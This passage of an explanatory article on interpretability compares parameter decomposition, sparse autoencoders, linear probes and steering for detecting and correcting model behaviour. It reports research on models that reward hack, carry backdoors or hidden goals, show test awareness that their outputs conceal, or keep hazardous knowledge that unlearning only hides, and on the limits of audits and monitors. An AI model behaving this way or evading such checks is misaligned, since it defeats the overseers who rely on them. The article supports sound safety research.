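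A second network estimates how necessary each piece is on each token, from 0 to 1. The researchers then weaken the pieces it rates as unnecessary, both in random combinations and in combinations an algorithm picks to do the most damage, and train the pieces so that the model's output changes as little as possible. Testing combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 3 to a result and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result by 3. A method that removes all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once would miss both. In a post announcing the work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team says this casts some doubt on circuits found without such tests.

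The same requirement discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies. If the method did this and marked only one copy as necessary on each token, the test would leave many of the others partly switched on, and their combined output would spoil the result. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed about the same, while the comparison dictionaries kept using more entries as they grew.

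About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were ever used, and each token needed 205 on average. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as learned features. The method also covers attention layers, which have no neurons. Pieces in these layers usually spanned several attention heads, the parallel parts that make up each layer.

The division is still far from exact. Braun and colleagues give the share of the original training at which the model had reached the same loss:

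| Pieces left on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces above a cut-off | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8–12% |

For comparison, they cite 10% for OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features, which replaced only one layer of GPT-4. But the pieces also failed when the algorithm searched longer for a damaging combination. With 160 steps instead of 20, the difference from the original output grew about thirtyfold. Some pieces that the method marks as unnecessary must therefore matter in certain combinations, though the researchers argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable.

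Linsefors cites the number of pieces as evidence against superposition in the neurons. The whole model, including attention, uses 9,972 pieces, fewer than its 12,288 neurons. If its MLP layers held many more concepts than neurons, we would expect more pieces. However, the method may have missed rare ones, as the gap in loss suggests. The low count is also evidence against the neuron as the natural unit, because it means some mechanisms probably involve several neurons.

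Two runs could find the same number of pieces without finding the same pieces. The team nevertheless described the approach as "more-or-less ready" for larger models when it announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. If the approach succeeded on a model with several billion parameters, and did so again from different starting points, its pieces would be the strongest candidate for a natural unit.

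### Computation without a matching feature

All these methods produce lists of parts, and a list may be the wrong way to describe some of what a model does. Hewitt cites Lewis Smith's distinction between a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which models represent some concepts as directions, and a strong version, in which they represent all concepts that way. A lot of evidence supports the weak version, but a catalogue of directions can be complete only if the strong version is true.

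Some parts of a computation are hard to explain because they don't stand for anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a model might have something similar. An explainer that looks at the passages where the counter is high would find no common topic, because understanding the counter requires knowing the procedure it belongs to.

A label can also leave the mechanism unexplained. Saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" identifies where the answer appears but not how the model reaches it. The feature might detect only the alphabet, or it might depend on grammar, and these two mechanisms would behave differently on unfamiliar text.

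Models may also learn things that no feature represents. A chess program can move its knights correctly without storing the rule anywhere, if many small circuits together produce only legal moves. Each circuit could have an accurate description that doesn't mention the rule. Someone searching those descriptions for "how knights move" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the program hasn't learned it.

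Tigges and colleagues partly avoid these problems by describing neurons in terms of the circuits around them, which would give the counter a sensible description. The knight example is harder because the rule is a property of all the circuits together. It is unknown how much of a language model's behaviour is like this, and no test of individual units can measure it.

### Building models with readable units

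Instead of searching for units in a finished model, developers could train the model to have readable ones. Korznikov and colleagues' small model is a test of this. With only eight neurons active per layer on each token, each neuron has to specialize. GPT-4o mini described 100 of them and then used the descriptions to sort active from silent passages. Guessing would score 0.5:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score |
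|---|---|---|
| Smallest ordinary model | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary model with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary model with the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The fairest comparison, with the model that predicts text equally well, is 0.866 against 0.605. Extra width alone explains little of the gain. What the neurons respond to also matters, since detectors of single words can score well even in untrained networks. The neurons that the researchers inspected by hand included one that responds to planning verbs and one that responds to the moral at the end of a story, so at least some do more than detect single words.

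The sparse model needs eight times as many MLP neurons as an ordinary model with the same loss, and it has to compute all their activations to find the top eight. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. They suggest that mixture-of-experts designs could provide the extra width with little added computation. Some of that width is wasted in the widest model with eight active neurons, where 23% of neurons almost never fired. These results come from five-layer models trained on simple children's stories, and the researchers say that such models cannot represent abstract reasoning.

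Because the sparse model's units are known, the team could also use it to test other methods. They gave a sparse autoencoder exactly the right number of entries and the right sparsity for one layer. Even under these unusually favourable conditions, the standard autoencoder mostly failed to recover the units that produced the activations, with an average similarity of only 0.465 between a neuron's true output vector and the closest entry. A transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the output from itself, reached 0.709.

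The company Guide Labs has tried a different design at a much larger scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that they built around a list of more than 33,000 concepts. They extracted the concepts from millions of documents and had an automatic annotator label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Just before the output, a special layer expresses the model's internal state as a sum, so that the score of every possible token divides exactly:

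score = share from labelled concepts + share from unlabelled concepts + remainder

The concept layer lets anyone see how much a concept such as "legal terms" contributed to a word, and turn that concept up or down. It accounts for 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the layer over a thousandfold range of training compute and found a small penalty that stayed constant as compute increased. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

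This design removes the problem of labelling units afterwards, because the developers choose the concepts before training. It can't guarantee that the model uses only those concepts, which is why the sum has an unlabelled share and a remainder. The exact division also applies only to the last step. The concept layer can show that "danger" contributed heavily to a refusal, but the reason "danger" was active lies in the ordinary transformer layers underneath, which contain most of the parameters.

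## Do explained units help to find and correct unwanted behaviour?

Explained units could be useful even if a model has no natural parts and the descriptions are only roughly right. One way to test this is to use them for a task, such as flagging dangerous requests, and compare the results with those of a simpler method. Researchers made this comparison for learned features in three 2025 studies, and the simpler methods mostly performed better.

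### Detecting harmful requests

The standard simple method for detection is a linear probe. Researchers collect examples with and without the property they want to detect, and fit one weight for each number in the activation vector x:

probe score = w · x + b

A probe needs labelled examples, but nobody has to explain any part of the model.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect prompts in which a user wants Gemma 2 9B to do something harmful. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful requests and giving some harmful-looking text an innocent purpose, such as asking how many words it contains. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

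The linear probe did better than the learned features on these unfamiliar prompts, contrary to the researchers' expectation. They had reasoned that a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data than one that can use every number in the vector. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single feature could fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

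One cause was information that the dictionary loses. If x̂ is the rebuilt vector and e is the error, an ordinary probe reads

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

and a probe that sees only x̂ misses the last term. When the team trained linear probes on rebuilt vectors, performance dropped by only about 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. An AUROC of 0.95 instead of 0.999 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs instead of 0.1%.

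*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), covers many more datasets. They concentrated on difficult conditions, where they thought a ready-made set of concepts would help most. Features did better than simple methods on some datasets, mainly, according to Smith and colleagues, when many of the labels were wrong. But people have to choose a method before they see the test results, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a toolkit of simple methods with one that also included features. Adding the features brought no consistent improvement. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they leave open the possibility that some future kind of autoencoder could do better.

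Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that such experiments test whether a classifier does better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, rather than really testing dictionaries. He saw no strong reason to expect that it would, and argued that even features that captured everything in a model perfectly might not make classifiers generalize better.

A reader in the same discussion argued that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels learns the benchmark's version, so it would score higher on the benchmark than a feature for the model's version, even if that feature predicted the model's behaviour better. The reader suggested testing how well features predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse.

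Both objections seem right, but they support features as descriptions of a model, not as detectors. A probe is the better starting point for anyone who wants to block harmful requests and has examples of them. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, also uses probes for monitoring. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a high score, and the company says they need little enough compute to run in real time.

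### Steering towards a chosen concept

To correct a model's behaviour, researchers have to change what it does as well as detect it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both jobs on two Gemma 2 models. They took their concepts from the labels of learned features, 500 for each of four layers. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while also working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then graded the answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (c), its relevance to the instruction (i) and its fluency (f). The total is the harmonic mean:

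score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent answer that is all about the bridge but ignores the instruction gets 2 for mentioning the bridge, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, and its total is 0. If it partly follows the instruction, its instruction score rises to 1 and its total to 1.5.

The best way to steer was to ask. A prompt telling the model to include the concept beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second. Learned features did worse than a very simple steering vector called the difference in means:

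w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Features also did worse than this vector at detecting concepts. The detection test was fairly demanding because it included passages that used a related word in a different sense.

The simple vector is also cheap. Wu and colleagues used 144 generated examples per concept, at less than $0.00006 each, so the data for one concept cost less than a cent. Chris Potts, a co-author of the study, has estimated that the computation needed to train Gemma Scope, the set of dictionaries they tested, cost $210,000 to $350,000. The lower amount would pay for examples of more than 20 million concepts.

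Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame much of the poor steering on the labels. They relabelled the features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity picks out the posts with that tag:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

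TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, FP is the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. If a feature picks out 40 of 50 posts tagged as baseball and 10 untagged posts, its F1 is 0.8. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted this measure so that scores for common and rare tags were comparable, discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

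These features steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, though less well than a prompt. So some learned features are good steering vectors, and the existing labels don't reliably identify them. That fits the earlier finding that a description of what triggers a unit is a poor guide to its effects. But the 50 best matches aren't representative of a whole dictionary, and the method needs labelled posts, which makes it less clear why one would need a dictionary.

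Jørgensen and Hansen also call the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. This hardly matters for everyday use, where people only need a method that works, but it matters more for unwanted behaviour. A model will readily write about the concepts in AxBench when asked, but a model with a hidden goal may not drop that goal when told to.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

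Many supporters of dictionaries now say that dictionaries are mainly useful for discovery. Researchers have to choose in advance what a probe will detect, but a list of active features can suggest things they had not thought to look for.

In Smith and colleagues' data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well partly by recognizing questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The correction also helped the linear probes, so the features contributed to the probes' near-perfect scores, even though the probes outperformed them.

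However, simpler methods can also find such faults. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by reading the passages that an ordinary probe scored highest. Finding a fault in the data also doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the model. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers could use Gemma's features to check a dataset before training a different model on it.

A similar thing happened in an auditing game, an exercise in which investigators search for a goal that colleagues have trained into a model. Features had looked impressive there, but according to Marks, who worked on the game, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. He thinks this mainly shows that training data is easier to understand without looking inside the model than he had realized, so interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks. He concludes almost nothing from it about dictionaries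 in particular.

The search for unwanted behaviour seems more promising when researchers compare a model before and after a change. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers looked for features that became stronger in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen models, and used individual features as clues to what had changed. They stopped when they learned of similar work at OpenAI.

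Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He attributes more to cases where people know what they're looking for but can't collect examples that isolate it. Suppose a model might be giving either the answer it represents as true or the one it predicts its user believes. These answers are the same whenever the user is right. If researchers can only check answers to questions that people get right, no labelled examples will separate the two mechanisms. But someone who could recognize the relevant features might be able to switch one mechanism off.

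Marks and his colleagues tried to correct a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and uses gender as a shortcut. They removed the features they judged to be about gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text, a simpler method, again did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. His argument still applies to concepts that can't be removed by deleting words, such as what a model has inferred about its user, but it needs evidence from a harder test. A reader replied that such cases may be rare if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as they do into interpretability.

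Potts doubts that dictionaries allow free discovery, because their size is fixed and, if a concept is missing, researchers can't tell whether the model lacks it or the autoencoder failed to find it. But he also thinks the field overreacted twice, first by adopting dictionaries before there was much evidence and then by abandoning them too abruptly. The 2025 studies support a position close to his. They are strong evidence against using learned features as detectors when labels are available, but they give little reason to stop using them to generate hypotheses.

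### Neurons chosen by their descriptions

In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on the same two tasks, detection and steering. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons using three kinds of information: the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, its automated description, and the words that the J-lens gives for its output. They trained nothing and used no labelled examples. This tests fairly directly whether explanations are useful, because bad explanations would lead to the wrong neurons being chosen.

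The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than two other methods that need no labels, searching for keywords and searching for text with a similar meaning. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still, as they did in 2025. The neurons are therefore a plausible tool for Marks's cases, where nobody can supply labels. Harmful text isn't such a case, because people can label it easily, and the comparison depended on those labels. Having a capable model read every passage also requires no labels. It would be a stronger competitor than keyword search, but it would take much more computation than checking a few neurons that the model being studied computes anyway.

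The neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. This is better than learned features did in AxBench, perhaps because Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by what they add to the output, but the two results come from different tests. Prompting beat all the trained methods in AxBench, so a neuron that matches those methods may still do worse than prompting.

The neurons may be most useful to auditors, who could easily miss a backdoor if they read only a model's outputs. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with the originals and found the neurons responsible for backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. But researchers had deliberately trained these behaviours into the models, and a behaviour that developed gradually during the original training may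 be spread over more neurons.

Evidence from audits of commercial models is more indirect. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of test awareness that the model's outputs did not reveal. Their method describes whole activations rather than individual units, so its success supports looking inside models during audits but not necessarily explaining their units.

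### Why detecting a behaviour is not enough to correct it

A direction that reveals a behaviour may be useless for stopping it. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models along the direction of a probe they built from questions that Anthropic had used to detect such backdoors. Steering in this direction worked no better than steering in random ones. No single change switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking the models.

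The reason may be that a probe finds anything that goes along with the behaviour, including its side effects, and changing a side effect doesn't change the behaviour that causes it. A direction based on the phrase that triggers the backdoor worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the phrase. This was a small project, and other probes or larger models might give different results. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a correction may look safer than it is.

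In principle, neurons have an advantage over probes for correcting unwanted behaviour, because the model itself adds a neuron's output vector to the residual stream. But an auditor still has to find the neurons that cause the behaviour. If several routes lead to it, blocking one may only make the behaviour harder to detect.

Unlearning is a correction that can look more effective than it is. Developers train a model to forget a hazardous subject, then check that it answers fewer questions about the subject correctly. But a model can get the same score whether it has lost the knowledge or merely fails to use it. In the publicly available models that Shone and Dunlap examined, most of the methods seemed only to hide the hazardous knowledge. When unlearning had an effect beyond the training text, it appeared to work rather like a backdoor, presumably with some neurons detecting the subject and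 others then disrupting the answer.

In this case, studying neurons changed the conclusion about real, though experimental, models. A simpler check is to train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge comes back quickly. That could show that the knowledge had survived, but not how the unlearning method had hidden it, which a developer needs to know to design a better method.

### Finding a problem and ruling one out

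An incomplete catalogue can be enough to find a problem. Suppose a behaviour leaves traces in m units, and each unit has a probability c of having a description good enough for an auditor to recognize. If the units are independent, the chance that at least one of them gives the behaviour away is

1 − (1 − c)ᵐ

If each of ten units independently has a 30% chance of having a good description, the chance that at least one does is about 97%. The chance that all ten do is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

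The 97% figure is probably too high, because gaps in a catalogue tend to occur together. Dictionaries miss rare concepts, so if a behaviour is rare, all ten of its units may be missing for the same reason. In the worst case, ten units are no more useful than one, and the chance of finding the behaviour is 30%. Investigators can still start from one good clue and use other methods to confirm or reject it.

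This fits Marks's view that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He contrasts this with enumerative safety, the plan to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous. He thinks this plan was the reason many people were excited about sparse autoencoders. The plan needs a nearly complete list with nearly all descriptions correct, and no existing catalogue is close to that.

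An audit that finds nothing is still some evidence that a model is safe. If p is the probability of a problem before the audit and s is the chance that the audit would find it, then, ignoring false alarms, the probability afterwards is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Take a p of 10%:

| Chance that the audit finds a real problem | Probability of a problem if it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% |
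| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An audit can be worth doing without examining every unit, but its value depends on how likely it is to find a problem that exists, which is hard to know. Researchers can estimate this likelihood by hiding behaviours in models and counting how many the auditors find. The estimate applies only to the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to hide. A real problem could be of another kind, and a model that developed it over months of training might represent it differently from one that learned it in a short fine-tuning run.

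It is harder to show that a correction worked than to show that it failed. An auditor can prove that an unlearned model still has dangerous knowledge by finding one route to it, but proving that the knowledge is gone requires excluding every route, including those through units that have no description or a wrong one. A developer who switches off the ten neurons that an audit identified can check that the behaviour has stopped on the audit's examples, but an eleventh neuron may still produce it on a prompt that nobody tried.
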